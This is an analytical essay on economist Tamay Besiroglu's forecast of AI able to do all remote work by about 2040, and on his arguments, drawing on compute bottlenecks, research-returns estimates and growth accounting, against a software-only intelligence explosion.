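# Tamay Besiroglu's AI timelines and his case against a software-only intelligence explosion

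## Besiroglu's forecast and the record of AI progress behind it

Tamay Besiroglu researches the economics of artificial intelligence. He co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that collects data on AI progress, and then Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In April 2025 he estimated that AI able to do every remote job would arrive around 2040, later than most people in the San Francisco AI scene expected. He thinks such AI will bring explosive economic growth, meaning about 30% a year or more. But he doubts that this growth will begin with AI systems improving their own software, which many people with earlier forecasts expect.

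Besiroglu came to AI from economics. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was a graduate student doing economics research at Cambridge when he got to know Ege Erdil, then a computer science undergraduate in Ankara, on a chat server for the forecasting site Metaculus. He later did research at MIT, where he grew unhappy. He found it hard to hire people or scale up projects, and the head of his group had little interest in work that would be difficult to publish. He founded Epoch with Jaime Sevilla and others in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and later hired Erdil.

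Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the case for explosive growth in a 2023 paper, and Besiroglu defended that case against the economist Matt Clancy in their piece *The Great Inflection?*. In *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, Clancy wrote that Besiroglu thought growth of 20% a year or more was pretty likely once AI could do every kind of human mental work, while Clancy himself thought it pretty unlikely. In April 2025 Besiroglu, Erdil and a third Epoch researcher, Matthew Barnett, launched Mechanize. The three often write and speak together, but their views differ enough that it matters which of them made a given claim.

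Besiroglu's date is for the arrival of a *drop-in remote worker*, an AI that can do everything a human can do in a job done entirely by computer. It doesn't cover physical work, which would also need robots. The usual term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is less specific, since people use it for anything from a program that does well in college exams to one that transforms the human condition.

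The best-known statement of the opposing view is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. In it, an American company automates programming and then AI research during 2027, and the automated researchers reach superhuman intelligence by about the end of that year. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has modelled the same feedback loop mathematically. In his models, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and more capable ones, and progress speeds up if this gain outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The result would be a *software-only intelligence explosion* (some writers say "singularity"), in which AIs improve AI software at an accelerating pace on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

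### The forecast and its history

Patel asked both guests when they expected a drop-in remote worker. Erdil said around 2045. Besiroglu said he was a little more bullish and asked whether the phrase meant everything that can be done remotely or only most of it. Erdil specified "literally everything", and Besiroglu then told listeners to take five years or 20% off Erdil's prediction. Taking off five years gives 2040, and taking 20% off the twenty years then remaining gives 2041. He gave no probability range and no separate date for an AI that does most remote tasks, though his question suggests he would have named an earlier one.

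The episode appeared on 17 April 2025 under the title *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (Metacast, 2025). On the recording, the thirty-year figure comes not from Besiroglu but from Patel, who asked why full automation of remote work should take "another 30". In a conversation with Barnett from about the same time, Erdil also gave roughly thirty years for an AI that could do any job that can in principle be done remotely, down from forty in November 2023. That is about ten years later than the estimate he gave Patel. Besiroglu defined his own date, 2040, by moving Erdil's earlier, so it is best read as a rough central guess.

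He had already bet publicly against fast progress and lost. In April 2022, he and Barnett wrote *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* in response to a forum post whose author saw a more than 30% chance that extremely dangerous AI was three to seven years away. They listed seven milestones, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a score above 90% on a set of competition math problems, a billion-dollar training run, and a robot that could wash dishes and put them away at human speed. They offered even odds that at most one would happen by the start of 2026, and one reader took the bet at $500 a side. Another took a version running to 2030, staking $1,500 against their $500. Barnett conceded in March 2023. Besiroglu conceded that December, two years before the earlier deadline.

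Barnett, speaking only for himself, later called almost all of the predictions poorly reasoned. He had looked at the mathematics problems and found that most were routine, but he still suspected that he and Besiroglu had been right about the dishes. He also still believed there was a huge gap between AI doing well on benchmarks and AI reshaping the economy. The lost bet shows that both men underestimated how quickly AI would pass tests, but the distinction is real, and Besiroglu's 2025 argument relies heavily on it.

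Besiroglu's April 2025 answer is his latest known forecast that gives a date. That May, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) wrote in *How to fully automate software engineering* that AI models beat most human engineers on narrow coding tasks but needed very close supervision. In *The future of AI is already written*, published that October, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) called the automation of virtually all jobs inevitable but gave no year. By August 2026 Mechanize was telling job applicants that "humans writing code is too slow" and that its engineers spend most of their time directing coding agents. The company's view of programming had changed considerably in a little over a year, but it is not known whether Besiroglu changed his date.

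FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, a 2026 comparison of published forecasts, shows that most forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, with Besiroglu as a named exception. Several then moved their dates later during 2025. Everyone in the comparison who updated between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. The author concedes that the definitions do not match perfectly, but a forecast from April 2025 is now old by this group's standards.

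### Who gains from the forecast

Mechanize builds simulated work environments and sells them to the leading AI laboratories. In these environments, a model attempts a task, such as debugging an application, and receives a grade that the laboratories use as a training signal. Mechanize's long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work in the economy. Besiroglu told the *New York Times* that the company wants a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", a remark reproduced in The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'*. *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims* (Dyos, 2025) quotes the company's figures for total wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Dyos also reported the anger the launch provoked. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US,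 called Besiroglu a traitor, and another critic took the launch as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into the building of frontier models.

Patel also has a stake in Mechanize as an angel investor, which he disclosed in the episode notes. He nevertheless argued for earlier dates throughout the interview.

These interests could push his forecast either way. A founder raising money for automation might be expected to say that automation is close. But a company that sells training for missing skills benefits if customers believe that important skills are missing and that training can supply them, which is roughly what Besiroglu argues. In *You Better Mechanize*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that believing AGI to be relatively far off was part of what made founding the company seem a good idea to the three founders. The 2022 bet supports the view that the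 belief came first, because Besiroglu was disputing short timelines three years before he had a company to promote.

### Counting capabilities

Patel asked why full automation of remote work should be decades away after so much progress in two years. Erdil first replied that no trend line gives a date. The share of the economy that AI has automated is tiny, so extrapolating it gives centuries, which neither guest accepts. Erdil proposed instead to count the large capabilities AI has gained, consider how long each took, and count how many it still lacks.

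Besiroglu measured the growth of *compute*, the amount of calculation used to train a model, in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. By his count, the compute behind the largest models grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude over roughly a decade, starting from the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012. He saw about three big capabilities emerge in that time: mastery of complex games such as Go, chess and Dota between 2015 and 2020, then sophisticated language, then abstract reasoning together with coding and perhaps mathematics. That is about one capability every three years, or one for every three orders of magnitude.

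Besiroglu suggested that AI still lacks coherence over very long tasks, agency and autonomy, and full multimodal understanding (handling images, sound and video as well as a person does). He did not claim that the list was complete. If these three are all that a drop-in remote worker needs, and AI gains one every three years, it would have them all after nine years, in 2034. If each takes three orders of magnitude more compute, all three would take nine orders of magnitude, a billionfold increase.

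Drawing on Epoch's work on energy supply and chip production, Besiroglu judged that training compute could grow by perhaps three or four more orders of magnitude before data centres, power plants and chip factories took up a sizable share of world output. At the rate he gave in comments on the forum LessWrong, four to five times a year, that would take four to seven years. This would be enough growth for one more capability. The other five or six orders of magnitude in the second count would have to come from cheaper chips and a larger economy. At 30% a year, the rate he associated with Moore's law in the interview, they would take another 44 to 53 years.

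His forecast rests on the compute count. He gave the calendar figure but immediately discounted it, because the past rate of one capability every three years coincided with a scale-up that cannot continue. His reliance on compute rather than the calendar also shows in a later remark from the interview. He said that if AGI did arrive in 2027, a software-only explosion would be quite likely, because so early a date leaves little time for compute to grow and the progress would have to come from software.

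Yet 2040 is decades earlier than the compute count implies when taken literally. Better software probably explains most of the difference. In the LessWrong comments, Besiroglu estimated that compute accounted for about two thirds of the gains from pre-training (the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text) between 2014 and 2023. Once later training stages and practical performance were included, he thought compute and software contributed about equally. He has not published a reconstruction based on an even split, but a rough one is possible. If compute contributed nine orders of magnitude in ten years and software contributed the equivalent of nine more, then three capabilities took eighteen. Compute can supply three or four of the next eighteen. At its old pace of 0.9 a year, software would take about sixteen years to supply the rest, which gives a date of 2041.

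| Capabilities still missing | Calendar count | Compute and software together |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 2031 | about 2035 |
| Three | 2034 | about 2041 |
| Four | 2037 | about 2048 |

The match with his forecast is weak evidence for it. If the past growth took the thirteen years since AlexNet rather than ten, the middle row moves to about 2046. The reconstruction also assumes that software keeps improving at the old rate after compute slows down, which Besiroglu doubts because he thinks research on methods itself depends on growing compute. Most importantly, adding or removing one capability shifts the answer by six or seven years, and nobody has a principled way of drawing up the list, which counts Go and Dota as one item and reasoning and code as another. The underlying claim is that in early 2025 AI was about halfway between AlexNet and a remote worker. Someone who thinks it was three quarters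 of the way there can accept all his compute figures and still arrive at a date around 2030.

The estimate of only halfway rests partly on a view about jobs. Patel asked Besiroglu and Erdil how much it would change their minds if models could book a flight by the end of 2026. Erdil expected this by the end of 2025 and thought it would mean little, because booking flights is a small part even of a travel agent's work. Patel objected that everything else people do on a computer is made up of similar steps. Erdil answered that everything people do in the world is made up of simple movements, and the hard part is putting them together. Besiroglu agreed that booking a flight is very different from being able to use a computer fully.

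### Moravec's paradox

The other part of the answer is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. AI tends to advance quickly on tasks that people find hard, such as chess or advanced mathematics, and slowly on tasks that people find easy. Besiroglu called this a very important framework for his thinking and explained it by evolution. Advanced language is perhaps 100,000 years old, and chess and Go are far younger. Natural selection has had little time to improve such skills, and little pressure to do so, because they did not help our ancestors much. Humans are therefore poor at them in absolute terms, and a machine can catch up quickly. Abilities that selection has refined for much longer are far harder for a machine to match.

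Besiroglu argued that test results are weaker evidence of broader ability in AI systems than in people. People who are good at competitive programming also tend to be good engineers and to get things done generally, so an employer can reasonably infer those abilities from that skill. His example in April 2025 was OpenAI's o3-mini, in its high-effort setting, which seemed to be the best model at competition problems but not at helping people write code. On this view, the impressive results of recent years cover a narrow part of what a worker does and justify only a small change in the forecast date.

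Erdil and Barnett took the idea further in their own conversation. Erdil proposed that the more people differ at a skill, the less evolution has refined it. Taking chess programs from middling club player to world champion required about five orders of magnitude of added compute and better software. Human brains differ far less than that in size and energy use, so selection must never have worked on chess skill. Barnett pointed out that nearly everyone can assemble flat-pack furniture, and nobody is thousands of times better at it than anyone else. Erdil put agency and common sense in the same class as furniture assembly, and saw much slower AI progress there than in mathematics. Anthropic's model Claude, playing the video game Pokémon, could explain how to get out of a certain cave but took some 72 hours to do it. Erdil admitted that the rule has counterexamples.

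Patel argued that the same paradox suggests AI should learn long-term planning soon. He pointed out that no animal can do remote work either, and said humans differ from animals in being able to form a long-term plan and carry it out in surroundings their ancestors never met. That would make planning a recent acquisition, like chess. Erdil replied that animals do pursue long-term goals, and that humans added language and culture, which let each generation learn from far better material than raw experience.

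This seems to me the weakest point in the use Besiroglu makes of the paradox.

The paradox ranks skills by evolutionary age, and the two sides disagree about how old the most important skill is. Nobody in the exchange offered a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

### Is the missing part small?

Patel's main objection was based on "unhobbling", a term from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. On this view, current models already have most of the intelligence they need, but avoidable restrictions hold them back. Developers train them mostly on text, give them only a few minutes' worth of context about a job, and until recently gave them no chance to think before answering. Patel argued that removing a restriction is easier than inventing a capability. He pointed out that turning a raw language model into ChatGPT took about 1% additional compute, and that the training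 that produced reasoning models also used a small fraction of the total. He asked why operating a computer over long periods should be any different.

Besiroglu first replied that five years earlier, someone could have said the same of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess and Go, claiming that it was a small general intelligence that only needed some text and some context. He said that this would not have worked and that developers had to rethink how they trained models.

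He then argued that reasoning looks easy only in hindsight. A team that set out to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have found the task insurmountable. It would have needed tens of thousands of graphics chips working together, with new engineering problems at each order of magnitude, and tens of trillions of tokens (word fragments) of text to give the model knowledge worth reasoning with. It would also have needed to make the model run fast, because this kind of training has the model produce very long attempts at each problem. The final 1% was easy because other people had spent years on the work beneath it. In three or five years, he said, the step that unlocked agency may also look fairly simple, after years of work on hardware, scale and complementary innovations.

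Patel replied that developers in 2015 had nothing to build reasoning on, whereas those in 2025 could start from a pre-trained model and known methods for training it further. Erdil countered that AlphaZero had also looked like something to build on, until people tried to extend it to mathematics and got poor results.

Besiroglu's hindsight argument shows that the effort needed for the last step toward a capability is a poor guide to the total effort behind it. But it cannot show that agency needs a new foundation, and those who hold the unhobbling view think no new foundation is needed. His remark about three or five years leaves room for agency to arrive by 2030, which is about when, by his figures, compute stops growing cheaply.

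## Research returns and compute: the dispute with Davidson's models

A date around 2040 is based partly on the assumption that AI software will keep improving at roughly its old pace. The feedback loop in Davidson's models could sharply increase that pace. If AIs do all of a company's research and find an algorithm that halves the computation each copy needs, the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips. The larger workforce then finds the next improvement sooner, unless that improvement is too much harder to find.

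This workforce could be very large from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer's chips could already run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems. Such developers now employ thousands. The co-authors include Davidson and Daniel Eth, who worked with him on an earlier report.

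Economists usually describe the growing difficulty of finding ideas with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here A is software efficiency, I is research input and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra research input speeds up progress at a given moment, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. Dividing λ by β gives r, the *returns to research effort*. If r is 2, doubling research input eventually doubles efficiency twice.

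Once AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research input I rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, software improves exponentially at a constant rate. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls even though the loop keeps adding researchers.

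### Estimates of research returns

Both sides start from estimates that Besiroglu helped to produce. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted the Jones equation to several kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, a chess engine, for which they had 255 measurements of efficiency and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. For each of the other fields, they had only a single average rate of improvement, and they measured research input by the number of people publishing papers.

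| Field | Improvement in efficiency | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish), 2013–2024 | 55% a year | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | doubled every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), 2015–2019 | doubled every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles), 1997–2018 | doubled every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
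| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints), 1998–2018 | doubled every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Small differences in r have large consequences. Each doubling of efficiency would take about three quarters as long as the one before with the median exponents for computer vision, but 6% longer with those for chess.

The estimates do not distinguish between these two futures. Only the range for SAT solvers excludes an r of 1, and the chess figure is not significantly below 1. In the fields with one data point, the starting assumption was itself centred on 1. The results also depend on the method, since simply dividing the growth of Stockfish's efficiency by the growth in testing gives an r of about 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The chess estimate is also hard to apply to this debate because it measures input in tests, which need machines,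 and a software-only explosion is supposed to happen without many more machines.

Erdil and colleagues applied the same equation to productivity in the whole US economy and got an r of about 0.25. But they found only weak statistical evidence that the number of researchers had affected productivity, and they stressed that their software results were tentative. In 2025 Erdil and Barnett summarised the software work in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They wrote that if researcher effort is the only input, a software-only singularity is "about as likely as not".

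Newer estimates are close to the 2024 medians for computer vision and reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that puts r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else limited progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

### The compute objection

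Besiroglu thinks the need for *experimental compute* would get in the way of a software-only intelligence explosion. Researchers need this compute to test AI methods, and adding more researchers cannot simply replace it. He told Patel that traditional software improves by about 30% a year, close to the pace of Moore's law, and that AI software began to improve faster when the compute behind it began to grow faster. Erdil and Barnett estimate that experimental compute and AI software efficiency both grow three- to fourfold a year.

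He also pointed out that new methods tend to come from laboratories with many chips and seldom from universities. Many of these methods were ways to exploit hardware. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, allows more of the work to run in parallel. FlashAttention speeds up one of the transformer's main operations. Developers use the Chinchilla scaling laws to decide how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data.

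This evidence is suggestive at best. In the 2024 data, linear programming improved by only about 12% a year, far slower than hardware. The rate for SAT solvers does match Moore's law, but that is because Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho derived it from Moore's law and another paper's finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. FlashAttention can also support the opposite conclusion, since its inventors got more out of existing chips by thinking harder, and automated researchers would do the same.

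Patel objected that compute and progress could rise together without one causing the other. He said OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with far less compute, and Anthropic had since done something similar to OpenAI. Erdil replied that when two inputs complement each other, a shortage of either can hold back progress. A badly run laboratory wastes its chips, so a smaller rival can beat it even if compute is essential. Erdil thought the important question was how far software can improve while compute stays nearly fixed, and no company has run that experiment.

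### A worked example

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits output. Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they borrowed one of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. The standard formula for combining two inputs in this way is:

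F = [a·L^ρ + (1−a)·C^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

F is total research input, L is research labour, C is experimental compute, and a is the weight on labour. The figures below are illustrative, with σ set to 0.7, compute held fixed, and today's labour, compute and research input each set to 1.

| Research labour | Research input, compute weight 0.5 | Research input, compute weight 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
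| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| 100 times | 3.7 | 17 |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 | 33 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 53 |

With equal weights, going from thousands of researchers to millions multiplies research input by less than five. This ceiling limits the pace of research but not the level that software eventually reaches, so software could still improve a great deal, though ever more slowly as ideas got harder to find.

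Erdil and Barnett wrote that a σ of 0.7 would make an explosion fizzle out after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. They did not show the calculation, and Davidson wrote that he was not sure where the claim came from. One possible derivation uses the formula. Labour's output elasticity, the percentage rise in research input from 1% more labour, starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27 once labour has grown tenfold. Progress keeps accelerating only while r multiplied by this elasticity is above 1. After a tenfold gain, r would have to be above about 3.7, which is higher than every median in the 2024 estimates.

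The weight on compute matters as much as σ, and the right-hand column of the table is based on an attempt to estimate it. Kokotajlo asked a number of AI researchers how much their work would slow down with one thirtieth of the compute. According to Patel, they said they would make about a third of their normal progress. With σ at 0.7, that answer implies a compute weight of about 0.18, which raises the ceiling from 5 to 53.

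However, the survey cannot determine σ, because the same answer is also consistent with a σ of 1, a compute weight of about a third, and no ceiling.

Erdil doubted that researchers could answer the question Kokotajlo needed answered. Researchers may know what it would be like to lose most of their own compute, but they would still benefit from discoveries made by others who kept theirs. Nobody knows what would have happened if the entire industry had worked with thirty times less compute. Besiroglu added that researchers tend to overstate the importance of ideas because reviewers like stories about elegant insights. Some laboratories give different teams different amounts of compute and staff, and he wanted laboratories to publish comparisons of their own teams. Even those comparisons would not change his view much, because laboratories rarely let compute and staff get badly out of balance.

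### Davidson's reply

Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that such an explosion was plausible, drawing heavily on estimates by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho. It set σ at 1, which rules out a ceiling. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson later called the compute objection one of the strongest to his view and conceded that a σ of 1 was probably a bit too high.

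He gave several reasons to distrust estimates of σ from manufacturing. Economists usually estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production around whichever input has become plentiful. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research in days or weeks.

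The manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter ones. Davidson cited a survey by Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo of eight AI researchers. The median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if all researchers were as good as a company's top employee than if all were as good as its median one.

Davidson also found the implied ceilings too low to believe. He rounded the manufacturing figure and got a maximum of about six times today's pace, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. Such researchers could choose better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, run smaller ones and optimise every layer of the software. He thought a maximum below ten times today's pace was implausible and one below thirty times was somewhat implausible. He therefore put ρ between −0.2 and 0, or σ between about 0.83 and 1, with a ceiling of at least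 thirty times today's pace.

A high ceiling does not by itself produce an explosion, though. Even with σ at 1 and no ceiling, if labour and compute have equal weights, progress accelerates only when r is above 2. The median estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and linear programming are all below 2. Davidson therefore needs either large gains from smarter researchers or his further argument that experiments will come to need less compute.

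He argued that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Patel had made the same point to Besiroglu, who estimated that running a model as capable as the original GPT-4 had become perhaps a hundred times cheaper. If this is right, better software increases both inputs, and total research input rises in proportion to efficiency whatever the value of σ. The condition for an explosion is then once again that r is above 1.

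A sceptic can answer that low-compute experiments on models the size of older ones teach researchers little about the next model, and that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. More efficient software does not increase the number of those experiments, because developers use the same efficiency gains to scale up the largest runs.

Davidson replied that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He also argued that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. This historical argument is good against the view that only such experiments matter, but weaker against the view that they complement research labour, because the research workforce was growing throughout that period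 and could have made up for part of the loss.

Davidson's final estimate was a 10–40% chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defined an explosion as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. He was not sure he disagreed with Erdil and Barnett about the outcome. They had called a software-only singularity unlikely by default without giving a number, and most of Davidson's range is compatible with that.

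### Estimates from AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, August 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research itself. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that time. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using far more compute per researcher.

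When Whitfill and Wu measured compute as a raw quantity, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make a bottleneck unlikely. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, they estimated it at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. They concluded that an explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers alone could set one off.

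So the data favour Davidson or his sceptical opponent depending on what is measured. Neither estimate is robust. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the near-zero estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The higher estimate fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices another way, and a value below 1 implies a bottleneck.

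Even without a ceiling, compute may matter so much that labour alone cannot sustain the loop. A forum summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives an estimate with σ at 1 and the weight on compute at about two thirds. One per cent more labour then adds only a third of a per cent to research input, and returns fall by a factor of about three, to below 1. With that weight, researchers whose compute was cut to a thirtieth would keep about a tenth of their progress, whereas those in Kokotajlo's survey expected to keep a third.

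Work from 2026 has not settled the dispute. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They write that an explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but that nobody yet knows whether this is necessary. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI replacing human researchers but leaves out experimental compute, which it acknowledges could be a bottleneck.

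In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) instead asked how much each step in AI capability adds to the productivity of AI research. They measured capability with an index that Epoch maintains. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents launched, and they see signs that this figure is rising. On these figures, AI progress was not yet able to keep accelerating without more people or chips in September 2026, though they do not rule out that it soon will be.

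Besiroglu's doubts depend on when AGI arrives. He told Patel that the probability of a software-only singularity would be "quite high" if AGI arrived in 2027. An arrival that early, after so little growth in compute, would be evidence that software progress depends on compute less than he believes. His late forecast and his doubts about the explosion both rest on his belief about compute, so if that belief is wrong, he is probably wrong about both.

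## Growth accounting: why he puts broad automation ahead of automated research

Another of Besiroglu's objections to the intelligence explosion would hold even if software could improve quickly on a fixed stock of chips. He told Patel that the term fits AI about as poorly as "horsepower explosion" would fit the Industrial Revolution. Engines gave people far more physical power, but in the same period cities grew and agriculture, transport, law and finance changed. He thinks those changes may have mattered just as much. He expects very capable AI systems to be one part of a similarly broad change.

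The comparison depends on a view of how inventions come about. Patel asked why AIs would not simply invent whatever humans would have invented by 2050 and build it later. Besiroglu answered that invention and building rarely happen in that order. Nobody twenty years ago had a sketch of the 2025 solar panel. Manufacturers reached it by making panels and using what they learned to improve the next ones, a process economists call *learning by doing*. Erdil gave the example of Edison, who tried many filaments for the light bulb and then had to build power plants and lines, because American homes in 1880 had no electricity. Besiroglu added that the makers of the first semiconductors needed suppliers of germanium crystals, plenty of workers to help with experiments, and enough customers to repay the cost of development, none of which an inventor in a small economy would have had.

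He therefore says research is necessary but not sufficient for very fast growth. He compared it to food, which is also necessary, though growing more of it won't enable anyone to build a Dyson sphere (a structure that would capture most of a star's energy).

### Why he still expects explosive growth

Besiroglu thinks AI could make the economy grow much faster. Today people can reinvest income in more machines but not in more workers, and AI workers would let them do both. When Patel compared this to China's boom, Erdil replied that China had built up capital without a huge increase in its labour force, and Besiroglu said that scaling up both together would give much faster growth. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews similar models, in which AI raises the production of ordinary goods and capital in effect reproduces itself. In these models, growth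 typically speeds up and the share of income paid to workers falls.

Besiroglu also gave Patel a rough calculation. An H100, a widely used AI chip, costs around $30,000 and by some estimates does about as many operations per second as the human brain. If it could run software as good as the brain's, it could earn a human wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year and pay for itself within months. From this he inferred that the economy might double in about a year.

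The calculation shows why growth could be fast at first, but it is a poor guide to how long that pace would last. The first AI workers would earn human wages, but the billionth would earn much less unless factories, energy and everything else had grown to match. The calculation also leaves out electricity and buildings, and assumes that the hard problem of writing the software is already solved. Besiroglu partly wanted to show economists what a numerical argument looks like. He agrees with them that bottlenecks matter, but he wanted them to say whether bottlenecks would stretch the doubling time to two years, five, or more.

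### The US growth record

The fullest written case for broad automation is Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which Erdil and Barnett wrote without Besiroglu. They start from American labour productivity, which grew about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and ask how much of that growth came from R&D.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Share |
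|---|---|---|
| More capital per worker ("capital deepening") | about 0.95 | half |
| Private research | 0.2 | a tenth |
| Public research | 0.2 | a tenth |
| Everything else, including better management, learning by doing and the spread of know-how | about 0.55 | under a third |

The private figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The public figure relies on an academic estimate that government research, though only about a quarter of all research spending, has unusually large benefits for everyone else. Erdil and Barnett also put the output elasticity of labour at about 0.6, roughly five times that of research, and note that the United States spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They conclude that anyone who wants to produce the most value should automate whatever the economy spends the most on.

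Growth accounting divides up past growth without showing what caused it. Companies bought more computers largely because computers kept getting better, yet much of the resulting growth appears in the accounts as capital. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) treats new ideas as the source of all long-run growth, which is compatible with every number in the table. Barnett answers critics by distinguishing technological progress from formal research. He argues that progress also needs infrastructure, tools and ordinary labour, which broad automation would supply.

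The inference from the elasticities also leaves out how many workers each increase takes. Raising all labour by 1% adds 0.6% to output and raising research by 1% adds about 0.12%, but the first increase takes twenty times as many workers. An extra researcher therefore adds about four times as much output as an extra worker overall, the opposite of what the elasticities seem to show.

Two things reduce that advantage. First, the research elasticity covers laboratories and equipment as well as researchers. If researchers account for only half of it, the fourfold advantage falls to twofold, and if they account for a quarter, it disappears. Second, the return falls as more workers move into research. If both elasticities stayed constant, output would be highest with about one AI worker in six doing research, or one in eleven if the research elasticity is halved to allow for equipment. Today the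 share is about one worker in twenty-one, measured by pay. Research should therefore get a much larger share of labour than it does now, but most AI workers would still do something else. This supports Erdil and Barnett's main conclusion, but not the reason they give for it.

On the same figures, research could matter more than its small elasticity implies. Growth accelerates only if doubling every input that people can accumulate more than doubles output. Erdil told Patel that the elasticity of capital is about 0.3, so doubling capital and labour alone would multiply output by 1.87. Adding research at 0.12 raises that to 2.03, just over the threshold. Learning by doing could also push the multiple above 2, as Erdil and Barnett expect, but nobody has measured it well enough to be sure.

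### Revenue, output and AI progress

The essay's title is about value, but its argument mixes three separate questions: where AI will earn money, what will raise output most, and what will speed up AI itself.

The case for broad automation is strongest on revenue. Most of the benefit of a discovery goes to other companies and to customers, so automated researchers are worth less to the firm that pays for them than to society. Ordinary work is also a far bigger market than research, measured by wages. AI developers are a partial exception, because they can use automated researchers to improve their own products and keep a lead over competitors. The calculation above also favours broad automation on output, at least in total.

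Neither result is much evidence about AI progress, because the growth figures average over drugs, cars, farming and everything else, and AI research is a tiny part of the total. The 2024 estimates of returns to research by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho are also far lower for the whole economy than for any of the software fields. A company could put a tiny share of the world's labour into AI research and greatly speed up AI while adding almost nothing to measured output that year. Whether AI would speed up depends on the experimental compute bottleneck, which economy-wide accounts don't measure.

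Erdil and Barnett also argue that by the time AI can do all the work of research, it will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine. They took 14 tasks of medical scientists from a US government survey of occupations and judged that only 6, including just one of the five most important, needed nothing beyond abstract reasoning. Others, such as preparing tissue samples and following safety procedures with toxic materials, need a body. They then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they required only reasoning, complex use of a computer, or physical presence, and found that much of the work involved computer use or physical presence.

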